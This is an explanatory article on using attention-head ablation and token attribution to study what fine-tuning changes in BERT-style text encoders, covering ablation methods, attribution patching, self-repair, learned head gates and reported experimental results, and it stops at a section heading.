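# Attention-head ablation and token attribution as ways to explain what fine-tuning changes in a text encoder

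## Text encoders, fine-tuning and the two tools

A text encoder is a neural network that reads a whole text at once and returns vectors (lists of numbers), either one for each word or word fragment or one for the whole text. Search engines compare these vectors to find documents on the same subject, and classifiers use them to sort texts into categories. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented the best-known example. Few teams train an encoder from scratch for each task. Instead, they take pre-trained weights, called the base checkpoint, and train them further on data for their task, which is called fine-tuning. This usually works, but it slightly changes 110 million numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model now does differently with a sentence.

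Researchers often use head ablation and token attribution to explain what fine-tuning changed in a text encoder. Head ablation replaces the output of an attention head, one of the small parallel units inside the network, with an uninformative value and measures the effect. Token attribution scores each piece of the input by its contribution to a chosen output number. Whether the results of either method explain what fine-tuning did depends on how the encoder works, which weights the training changed, and exactly what the researcher wants to know.

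### One sentence through an encoder

Suppose a film site wants to sort reviews into positive and negative, and one review reads, "The plot is thin but the acting is superb." BERT splits the review into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words get one token each, and rare words are broken into pieces. If every word here is in the vocabulary, the review becomes ten tokens, including the full stop. BERT then adds a special classification token at the start and a separator at the end, so twelve tokens enter the network.

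For each position, BERT adds three learned vectors of 768 numbers: one for the token, one for its place in the sequence, and one that marks which of two sentences it belongs to (here there is only one sentence). The two occurrences of "is" start with different vectors because their positions differ. The twelve vectors then pass through twelve layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, a small network that processes each position separately.

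The attention part consists of twelve heads. Write $X$ for the table of vectors that enters a layer, with 12 rows and 768 columns in the example. Leaving out small constant terms, head $i$ computes the following, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues gave in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017):

$$\text{head}_i(X) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_i^Q)(XW_i^K)^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right) XW_i^V$$

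The matrices $W_i^Q$, $W_i^K$ and $W_i^V$ (query, key and value) each map a vector of 768 numbers to one of 64. The product of queries and keys gives a score for every pair of positions, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. This 12-by-12 table of weights is the attention pattern. The query and key matrices therefore determine which positions information comes from, while the value matrix determines what information moves. For example, if the row for "thin" has a weight of 0.6 in the column for "plot", then the value vector of "plot" gets 60% of the weight in the head's output for "thin".

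A further matrix $W_i^O$ expands the 64 numbers back to 768, and the layer adds the result to the vectors that came in:

$$X' = \text{LayerNorm}\left(X + \sum_{i=1}^{12} \text{head}_i(X)\,W_i^O\right)$$

Vaswani and colleagues wrote this step as concatenating the heads' outputs and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that splitting the matrix by head gives the same result, with each head adding its own term. They call the running total of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added the residual stream. Removing a single head makes sense because it takes one term out of a sum and leaves the other heads' terms in that layer unchanged.

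That account is slightly too simple for BERT. Elhage and colleagues studied tiny decoder models (text generators that process each token using only the text up to that point) and ignored layer normalisation, the LayerNorm above, which rescales each position's vector after every addition. In BERT, removing one head's term changes the scale of everything else at that position and the input to every later layer.

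BERT-base has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Each head has four 768-by-64 matrices, or 196,608 weights, so the heads together hold about 28 million of the model's 110 million weights. Ablating every head therefore covers roughly a quarter of the weights and leaves out the largest group, the feed-forward parts, which hold about 57 million.

BERT is eight years old, but its design is still in use. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) presented ModernBERT in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*. Its base version has 22 layers of 12 heads, or 264 heads in total. Every third layer lets each token attend to the whole text, while the other layers limit attention to a window of 128 tokens. ModernBERT also normalises the input to each part instead of the running total, which brings the total closer to a simple sum of the parts' outputs. According to *MoganBert-TR* (2026),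 which describes a Turkish encoder, the ModernBERT architecture is now the usual basis for encoders in particular languages.

A text encoder can also be made from a decoder. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes removing the mask that hides the right-hand context, so that every token can use context from both sides. *NeoMME* (2026) cites a comparison of encoders and decoders with the same model shapes and training data, in which encoders did better on classification and retrieval and decoders did better on generation.

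### From token vectors to a verdict

The last layer still outputs twelve vectors, but the film site needs one verdict, so pooling reduces them to one vector. The usual choices are to keep only the vector at the classification token, average all the vectors, or take the maximum in each of the 768 columns.

For classification, Devlin and colleagues keep the vector at the classification token and add a classifier layer, a matrix with one row of 768 weights per class. With two classes, that adds 1,536 weights, the only ones that do not come from pre-training. Multiplying the pooled vector by this matrix gives two logits, raw scores for "negative" and "positive", which a softmax turns into probabilities. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences with about 67,000 training examples, Devlin and colleagues reported 93.5% test accuracy for BERT-base. On the development set, Warner and colleagues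 list 93.1% for BERT-base and 96.0% for ModernBERT-base. A BERT-base fine-tuned on SST-2 is a good running example because the task is simple, the output is a single decision, and anyone can judge which words ought to matter.

Pooling affects what the tools can find. If the classifier layer reads only the classification token, a head in the last layer affects the prediction only through what it adds at that position, and what it adds at "acting" or "superb" has no effect. If the classifier layer reads an average over all twelve positions, what the head adds at any of them can affect the prediction.

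Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the classification token's vector is not a meaningful summary of the sentence before fine-tuning. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tested this by measuring how well the similarity of two sentence vectors tracks human ratings of similarity, as a rank correlation times 100 averaged over seven datasets. Without fine-tuning, the classification vector scored 29.19 and the average of the token vectors scored 54.81. Both were below the 61.32 scored by averages of GloVe vectors, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. After fine-tuning, BERT-base with averaging reached 74.89. The choice of pooling also matters much less after fine-tuning, when the classification token does only slightly worse than the average, as the survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) notes. Comparing that token's vector before and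 after fine-tuning therefore means starting from a vector that was close to useless as a summary.

### Which weights fine-tuning moves

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network, including the embeddings. Training starts from the base checkpoint plus a classifier layer with random weights, and each batch of labelled sentences adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the right label. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the data with small learning rates. They found that training the larger BERT on small datasets was sometimes unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result. Those runs started from the same base checkpoint and differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the classifier layer, which the random seed determines.

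Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) moves far fewer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a pre-trained matrix $W_0$ and train an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and their narrow dimension, the rank $r$, is small. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is identical to the base model when training begins. On SST-2, RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, scored practically the same with LoRA (95.1%, training 0.3 million weights) as with full fine-tuning (94.8%, training all 125 million).

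Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and left the feed-forward parts frozen. They treat a layer's query matrix as one matrix across all its heads, so the heads do not get separate updates. This complicates a head-by-head analysis, because the changes to all twelve heads depend on the input through the same few directions that $A$ picks out. A frozen part can also behave differently after fine-tuning, because its input from the layers below has changed.

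Contrastive training differs in its objective. Developers use it for embedding models, encoders whose product is the sentence vector itself. The training data consist of pairs of texts that belong together, and for each pair in a batch of $N$ the loss is, as Gao, Yao and Chen write it in *SimCSE* (2021):

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\text{sim}(h_i,\,h_j^+)/\tau}}$$

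The vectors $h_i$ and $h_i^+$ belong to the two partners, sim is the cosine of the angle between them, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes non-partners whose vectors are close to $h_i$. The loss falls when partners move together and when each text moves away from the other pairs in the batch. Gao and colleagues used sentence pairs in which one implies the other, and also tried pairing a sentence with itself, where the two vectors differ only because dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. They fine-tuned all parameters in both cases.

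The training objective and which weights to train are separate decisions, and current work combines them in different ways. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes contrastive training of all the weights of a Romanian model. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) pairs a contrastive loss with LoRA on attention and feed-forward matrices, and *Axis-LoRA* (2026) applies LoRA to encoders of BERT's size and below, for search in personal records. *Axis-LoRA* also shows that fine-tuning can change behaviour it was not meant to change. The average score on six general search tasks fell by 1.10 percentage points for a 22-million-weight encoder and by only 0.02 for one with 110 million.

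A contrastively trained model has no classifier layer and so no logits. Using either tool on it requires choosing another number to explain, such as the similarity of two particular sentences.

### Three questions about a fine-tuned model

The question "What did fine-tuning do?" can mean at least three things. One is what changed, which can be answered by comparing the weights of the base and fine-tuned checkpoints, or their vectors or attention patterns on the same sentences. This comparison requires neither ablation nor attribution, but a large difference may have nothing to do with sentiment.

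Asking what fine-tuning changes can also mean asking what the model uses now. Head ablation addresses this question for the network's parts, and token attribution addresses it for the words of the input. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) distinguish between looking at an attention pattern, which shows where a head attended, and ablating the head, which shows what happens without it. Still, both tools work on a single checkpoint, so a head they identify as important may not have changed during fine-tuning. For example, a head might link adjectives to their nouns, so that "thin" goes with "plot" and "superb" with "acting". Ablating it might ruin the sentiment classifier even though the head does exactly what it did before fine-tuning.

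Explaining what fine-tuning changes can also mean asking whether a particular change caused the new behaviour. Testing this requires undoing the change to see whether the behaviour disappears, or transplanting it to see whether the behaviour appears. Activation patching does this by copying an internal value from one checkpoint into the other. With LoRA, one can instead switch off the update to a single matrix and leave the others on, since Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting $BA$ recovers $W_0$.

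Comparing ablation or attribution scores from both checkpoints answers a question somewhere between these. It describes how the model's use of heads or words has shifted, which is more informative than a difference in weights but does not establish a cause. The film-review classifier also poses a practical problem, because the base checkpoint has no trained classifier layer and therefore no sentiment logit to explain.

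### Faithfulness

All of this assumes that the scores describe the model correctly. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A token attribution is faithful to the degree that its scores match what the model computes. A heat map that highlights "superb" is plausible, and one way to test whether it is also faithful is to delete "superb" and check whether the prediction changes.

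Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they could recognize errors from the highlighted punctuation, even though none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning.

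They also state some assumptions that usually go unstated in tests of faithfulness, without endorsing them. One is that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is doubtful even for the example sentence, where the effect of "but" depends on the clauses on either side of it. Another is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. This matters a great deal for fine-tuning, because two runs with different seeds may agree on nearly every review and still get different attributions. Under this assumption the method is at fault, but the two networks may have learned different ways to reach the same answers, in which case a faithful method should explain them differently.

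Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every such test, because an explanation is an approximation and will always be inaccurate for some input. They argue for judging faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or even for a given kind of input. A method could therefore be trusted on short film reviews and still need separate testing on legal contracts.

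## How an attention head is removed and its effect measured

Ablating an attention head means replacing the term it adds to its layer's sum. Researchers have used zero, an average, the head's output on a different text, and several other replacements. The choice of replacement can change the measured effect severalfold.

### Zero, uniform attention and the mean

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads one at a time in a BERT-base that they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They multiplied each head's term by a gate $\xi_h$:

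$$\text{MHAtt}(X) = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \xi_h\,\text{Att}_h(X)$$

Here $\text{Att}_h(X)$ is what head $h$ adds to the sum, which is its output after multiplication by $W_h^O$. With every gate set to 1, this is the ordinary model. To ablate a head, they set its gate to 0, left all the weights unchanged, ran the evaluation set and recorded the change in accuracy. Testing each head in BERT-base this way takes 144 runs.

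Zeroing shows how the model performs when a head adds nothing, but it may also give later layers an input they never received from that head during training. Before the matrix $W_h^O$, a head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, which equals zero only if the vectors happen to cancel. Zeroing also removes any constant part of the output, which the head adds for every text and which later layers may depend on.

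A gentler intervention keeps the value vectors and flattens the attention pattern. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted text, defines this for decoders. Position $i$, counting from zero, gives a weight of $1/(i+1)$ to itself and to each of the $i$ positions before it. In an encoder, the equivalent is to give each of the text's $n$ tokens a weight of $1/n$. In the twelve-token film review, every weight becomes 1/12 and the head adds the same vector at all twelve positions. This tests whether it matters where the head attends. A head that only collects sentiment words from the whole review might lose little, since "superb" still supplies a twelfth of the head's output.

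*Spontaneous Context Restoration* calls this "mean ablation", a name most other work uses for replacing a head's output with its average over many texts. That replacement keeps the constant part of the output and removes whatever varies from text to text. The researcher has to decide which texts to average over. An average over film reviews, unlike one over general text, preserves the information that the text is a film review. Averaging by position makes sense for the classification token, which always comes first, but the eighth token may be a noun in one review and a full stop in another, and the average of the head's outputs for those two tokens resembles neither output.

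### Outputs from another text

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a randomly chosen text. The head really does produce these values, although they may not fit the rest of the sentence. If the replacement for the example review comes from a scathing one, the later layers receive evidence for "negative" from that head and for "positive" from the others. The drop in performance then combines the loss of the right information with the effect of the wrong information.

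Counterfactual ablation reduces the mismatch by choosing the other text deliberately. For "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", one could use the same sentence with "wooden" in place of "superb". Both versions have the same number of tokens, so each position has an obvious partner. This is activation patching between two inputs, and it asks whether the head carries the difference between "superb" and "wooden". Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of a component $n$ as

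$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}}))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the chosen metric, $x^{\text{clean}}$ is the original text and $x^{\text{noise}}$ is its partner. The experiment can also run in the other direction, starting from the altered text and restoring the original value of one component. The two directions can give very different answers, as the two-head example below shows.

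Good partner texts are hard to find for many tasks. Swapping one word works for a short review with one decisive adjective, but not for a page-long ironic text.

### Optimal ablation, and how far the methods differ

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement can hurt a model. Deletion is the loss of information about the text that the component carried. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which can make the model treat the text as a different text, or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Zero ablation can cause the second kind of spoofing, and resampling can cause either. Someone who wants to know how much a model depends on a head is interested in deletion, so Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least damage:

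$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big)$$

$\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a)$ is the model with component $\mathcal{A}$ fixed at $a$, and the loss measures how far its predictions move from those of the intact model. The constant $a$ starts at the mean and is then improved by gradient descent.

No replacement that ignores the text can do less damage on average than $a^*$. The expected loss of a randomly drawn replacement is an average over the losses of the individual values, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Zero, mean and resample ablation all ignore the text, so any damage they do beyond that of $a^*$ must come from spoofing. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on the text and may carry some information about it.

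The methods were compared on the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, a decoder from 2019. Each prompt mentions two people and repeats one name, and the model has to predict the other.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled output | 17.7% | 0.828 |
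| Mean over counterfactual texts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual output | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as substituting the best constant, and substituting the mean did about three times as much. Zeroing and counterfactual ablation also have a rank correlation of 0.59, so their lists of the most important heads can be quite different.

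The figures come from one small decoder on one artificial task, so they do not show how large the gap would be in a BERT classifier. They are still a good reason not to compare a zero-ablation score from one study with a mean-ablation score from another. Optimal ablation scores are also harder to compare across two checkpoints. Each checkpoint gets its own $a^*$, and a head's score can change because the rest of the network performs better or worse with a constant in place of the head's output.

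### Holding later attention patterns fixed

Removing a head in layer 3 changes the input to layers 4 to 12, and so changes both where their heads attend and what they pass on. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, separate these effects by running each text twice. In the first run, they leave the model intact and record every attention pattern. In the second, they remove the head and make all the other heads use the recorded patterns, so the removal can affect later heads only through their value vectors.

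Suppose the layer-3 head marks "thin" as a description of "plot". The mark might affect where a later head attends, or the later head might copy it as content. Ordinary ablation measures both effects, while ablation with fixed attention patterns measures only the copying. Aoyama and Wilcox say that the two versions gave similar results, and they report only the fixed-pattern ones. However, they studied decoders with at most 410 million weights and measured how well the models' word probabilities predict human reading times. Their finding may not hold for an encoder classifier, so it is safer to run both versions there.

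### The gradient importance score

Michel and colleagues also wanted a score for every head without a separate run for each. They let the gate $\xi_h$ take any value and asked how fast the loss changes as it moves away from 1. Write $u = \sum_h \xi_h \text{Att}_h$ for the output of the attention part. A small change in $\xi_h$ moves $u$ in the direction of $\text{Att}_h$, so the chain rule gives

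$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} = \text{Att}_h^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u}$$

With the gate at 1, a change in $\text{Att}_h$ changes $u$ by the same amount, so the two have the same gradient. Taking the absolute value for each text and averaging gives the importance score:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \text{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \text{Att}_h(x)} \right|$$

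For a text of twelve tokens, the product sums the contributions from all twelve positions. If the loss were linear in $\xi_h$, this derivative would equal the amount by which the loss changes when the gate goes from 1 to 0. The score therefore estimates the effect of zeroing a head, and one forward and one backward pass produce it for all 144 heads.

Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial. Without it, a head that raises the loss on half the texts and lowers it equally on the other half would score zero. They also divide each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. This helps when ranking heads for removal but can mislead when comparing checkpoints. For example, if only two heads in a layer have nonzero raw scores, 3 and 4, their normalized scores are 0.6 and 0.8. If fine-tuning reduces the 4 to 0, the other head's normalized score rises to 1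 although its raw score is still 3.

Attribution patching applies the same approximation to a replacement from another text. Kramár and colleagues write it as

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

with the gradient taken on the original text. Putting zero in place of $n(x^{\text{noise}})$ leaves $-\text{Att}_h^\top\, \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial \text{Att}_h$, whose average absolute value is the score of Michel and colleagues before normalization. The gradient importance score is therefore attribution patching with zero as the replacement.

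The straight-line assumption often fails. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components and found an R² of only 0.27. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which the estimate can miss an important component:

- Attention weights can saturate. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change in the query has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, yet replacing the whole query could move the attention elsewhere. Their remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly and approximate only what comes after it.
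- Effects can cancel. Suppose a component adds 1.00 to the metric directly and subtracts 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the approximation puts the indirect part at −0.99, the estimate is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. They reduce this error by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute results.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on fourteen combinations of decoder and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of effects. They trace most of it to the curvature of the network after the patched component and add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

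$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $M$ is the metric, $\delta$ is the change in the component's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. On the two-names task in GPT-2, the correction lowered the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps lowered it to 3%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, the correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps brought it to 18%.

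They also propose a warning score, which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

Approximations like these are meant for models with very many components. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions in a 70-billion-weight model reading 1,024 tokens, whereas a BERT classifier has 144 heads. Michel and colleagues measured BERT's speed at about 125 examples per second on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, ablating each head in turn on 1,000 texts takes about 19 minutes, so there is little reason to use the gradient estimate instead of the exact value.

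### Two heads that do the same job

An exact ablation score can still mislead. For example, suppose a network outputs $\min(1, a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers that heads A and B write. A always writes 1, and B writes 0 before fine-tuning and 1 afterwards. Removing a head sets its number to 0.

| | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning ($a=1$, $b=0$) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
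| After fine-tuning ($a=1$, $b=1$) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Fine-tuning changed head B and left head A's output exactly as it was. After fine-tuning, removing either head alone has no effect, but removing both loses everything. A's ablation score has therefore fallen from 1 to 0, while B's is 0 at both checkpoints. A researcher comparing these scores might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning made A unimportant or changed what it does.

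The gradient score is no better. After fine-tuning, $a+b$ is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either number has no effect and both gradients are zero. The second derivatives are also zero, so Zhang and Wang's correction adds nothing and their warning score is zero divided by zero. The gradient exactly predicts the effect of removing one head here, but removing one head at a time cannot reveal a function that two heads share.

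Restoring a head gives a different result from removing one. With both heads removed, the output is 0, and putting back either A or B alone raises it to 1. Restoration therefore shows that each head is enough to bring the output back, whereas removal tests whether the network can do without it. Mean ablation would show no effect, even with both heads ablated together, because replacing each head's output with its mean at the fine-tuned checkpoint would leave it at 1.

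### Self-repair

In the example, B behaves the same when A is removed. In real networks, later components can change their outputs to make up for a removal, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from language models and found that another layer would compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a training method that rewards having a backup.

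*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair, in which later components compensate for the removal of a single head. It compared the head's direct effect with how far the logit of the correct next token fell when the head was removed. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to that logit, leaving out anything it does through later layers. If later components don't compensate, the logit falls by the full direct effect. If the direct effect is 2 and the logit falls by only 1.2, later components have made up 0.8. In several decoders, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, though it was rarely complete.

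*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced part of one case to particular heads. After ablating the three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output, it compared each later head's contribution to the answer before the ablation, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. A head's share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

Two heads that normally suppress the copied name accounted for 39% of the repair, because less copying upstream left them less to suppress. A head can therefore have a low ablation score even if it strongly affects the intact model's output.

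All these measurements come from decoders. In BERT, an encoder, Michel and colleagues found that they could remove most heads one at a time with little loss of accuracy. This could be due to self-repair, to heads sharing a job as in the two-head example, or to heads that do nothing for the task. Keeping attention patterns fixed during ablation can help a little in distinguishing these explanations, because it prevents later heads from compensating by attending elsewhere, although they can still compensate through their values.

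### Removing many heads and learning gates

Testing every combination of 144 heads is impossible, so researchers either sample combinations or search for a good one. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) sampled them in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. When they ablated one head at a time in a model that names the main object in a picture, in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the logit. They then ablated many different subsets of heads and fitted a linear regression, with one coefficient per head, to predict the logit from which heads were left on. The regression explained more than 77% of the variance on average in all ten models they tested.

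In the two-head example, fitting the same regression to the four combinations after fine-tuning gives A and B coefficients of 0.5 each. These describe the heads more fairly than two zeros, but they don't show that either head alone is enough. A's coefficient also falls from 1 to 0.5 between the checkpoints, even though A itself has not changed.

Learned gates search for a good combination. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put a gate $g_i$ on each of the 48 encoder heads of a translation model and trained the model to translate well with few gates open:

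$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big)$$

Gradient descent cannot directly minimize the number of open gates because that count has no useful gradient. Each gate was therefore a random variable between 0 and 1 that could equal exactly 0 or 1, and training penalized the probability that it was open. By the end of training, almost every gate was fully open or fully closed. With ten heads left, translation quality had fallen by only 0.15 points on the 100-point BLEU scale.

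But they trained the encoder's weights along with the gates. The surviving heads could learn to take over from the closed ones, so the result shows how few heads an encoder needs when it can adapt. This is a serious drawback for studying fine-tuning, because the measurement itself fine-tunes the encoder again.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, avoid the problem by freezing the model and training only the gates, one number between 0 and 1 for each head. A gate near 1 may mean that the head is useful or that it makes no difference. To tell these apart, they fit the gates twice, once with a slight push towards open ($G^+$) and once with a slight push towards closed ($G^-$). A head whose gate is open in both fits helps with the task, and one whose gate is closed in both interferes with it. A head whose gate is open in the first fit and closed in the second is irrelevant,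 and its irrelevance score is $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$.

In the two-head example, pushing the gates towards closed can shut one but not both, and which one shuts may depend on the random start. Nam and colleagues found something similar when they fitted gates to Llama 3 decoders with ten different seeds. On syntax questions in the 1-billion-weight model, 72.1% of heads counted as helpful in at least one run, but only 1.2% did in all ten. On mathematics, the figures were 81.1% and 38.3%. They conclude that these models contain many overlapping sets of heads, each good enough for the task. Comparing a single fit from before fine-tuning with a single fit from after would therefore be a poor test, because the labels can change this much even when the model stays the same.

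### Metrics and controls

The measured effect of removing a head depends on the metric. Suppose a positive review has a logit difference of 10 between "positive" and "negative", and two heads contribute 5 each. Removing one head halves the difference, but the probability of "positive" only falls from 99.995% to 99.3%. Accuracy does not change, so both heads look useless by that metric. The logit difference shows the effect of each head here because their contributions simply add up, but it cannot help when the overlap between heads lies deeper in the network.

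The measured effect also depends on whether the ablated model's predictions are compared with the correct labels or with the intact model's predictions. Removing a head that causes errors improves the score against the labels. Li and Janson instead measure the distance from the intact model's predictions, so they count that removal as damage. Their measure is better for explaining what a model computes, because the explanation should cover the model's mistakes too.

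A drop in performance also needs a comparison, because removing any group of heads may do some harm. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, selected eight heads in the decoder Pythia-410M using prompts made of repeated symbols. They then removed these heads and tested the model on a different task, in which it reads sixteen short reports and answers which of two claims has more support. As a control, they removed random sets of eight heads with the same number in each layer as the selected set.

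| Heads removed | Reduction in the logit effect | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight chosen on the reports task itself | 73.4% | 15.2 |
| Eight chosen on symbol prompts | 42.8% | 8.2 |
| Eight random heads from the same layers | 5.9% | 0.8 |

Matching the layers rules out the explanation that the chosen heads are in a more sensitive part of the network. These results have no confidence intervals, but a tenfold difference in accuracy loss is hard to attribute to chance. The control cannot rule out that another set of eight heads would have done just as well, and the learned-gate results suggest that such sets can exist.

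Li and colleagues add a recovery test, because a change after removing heads may only show that the intervention disrupted the model. They replace the chosen heads' outputs with their average from the opposite condition and check whether the answer moves by the expected amount. In the film-review classifier, this would mean taking a positive review, replacing the heads' outputs with their average on negative reviews, and checking whether the logits move to the values typical of negative reviews.

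As a control for ablating a single head in BERT, a researcher can easily ablate each of the other eleven heads in its layer. The largest effect measured among BERT's 144 heads will be partly due to luck, so it is best to choose heads using one set of texts and measure their effect on another.

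## What removing heads showed in fine-tuned encoders

Removing attention heads from a fine-tuned BERT usually does little harm and sometimes raises its score. Two teams reported this in 2019, and both concluded that many of BERT's heads are redundant. It is much harder to say what the result means for fine-tuning, because most of the experiments did not remove the same heads from the base checkpoint.

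### Heads and layers that BERT did better without

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base separately on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. One task, SST-2, uses film reviews. The other six involve comparing two texts, such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) or whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). To disable a head, they gave every token the same attention weight. They disabled single heads and then whole layers of twelve heads, without training the model further.

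On every task, disabling some heads raised the score. The best gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B, which rates how similar two sentences are, to 1.2 points on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, disabling even a randomly chosen head raised the score on average. Disabling the first layer raised the RTE score by 3.2 points. But on two larger datasets, QNLI and MNLI, disabling a layer could lower the score by up to 0.2 points.

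These gains are less impressive than they look. The RTE validation set has 277 sentence pairs, so 3.2 points is nine more correct answers. That gain is also the best result from twelve layers, and the 1.2-point gain on MRPC is the best from 144 heads. The same examples were used both to select these results and to measure them, and Kovaleva and colleagues give no significance tests. The average gain from removing a random head doesn't have this selection problem, but it appeared only on the two smallest datasets.

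Flattening a head's attention may also change the head's contribution rather than remove it. Kovaleva and colleagues found that many heads attend mainly to the classification token and the separator. Such a head adds much the same vector whatever the words are, and flattening its attention makes it add an average over all the words instead.

They also tested whether heads with a recognizable linguistic role matter for the tasks. Using 473 annotated sentences, they found two heads in the base checkpoint that link a word to its participants, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head in the fine-tuned models did not lower accuracy on any task, so they concluded that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on this information. That conclusion is too strong, because two heads with the same role could compensate for each other. Disabling both at once would have been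 a better test.

Another pair of heads did matter in both the STS-B and RTE models. These heads put high attention weights on words that occur in both sentences, which is a sensible way to compare two texts. Kovaleva and colleagues could not find a similar interpretation for the important heads on the other tasks.

In the same study, Kovaleva and colleagues compared each head's attention weights before and after fine-tuning by computing their cosine similarity, averaged over up to 1,000 validation examples. The last two layers changed most on every task except QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Fine-tuning also raised the scores by 35.9 points on average, and they attributed this gain to task-specific features in the last two layers.

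The comparison doesn't establish that. Attention in a top layer can change just because the layers below send it different vectors. The base checkpoint also scored 49.1% on SST-2, which is about chance for two classes. A model with an untrained classifier layer would score about this however good its vectors were, so some of the 35.9 points may come from training that layer.

### How many heads BERT can lose at once

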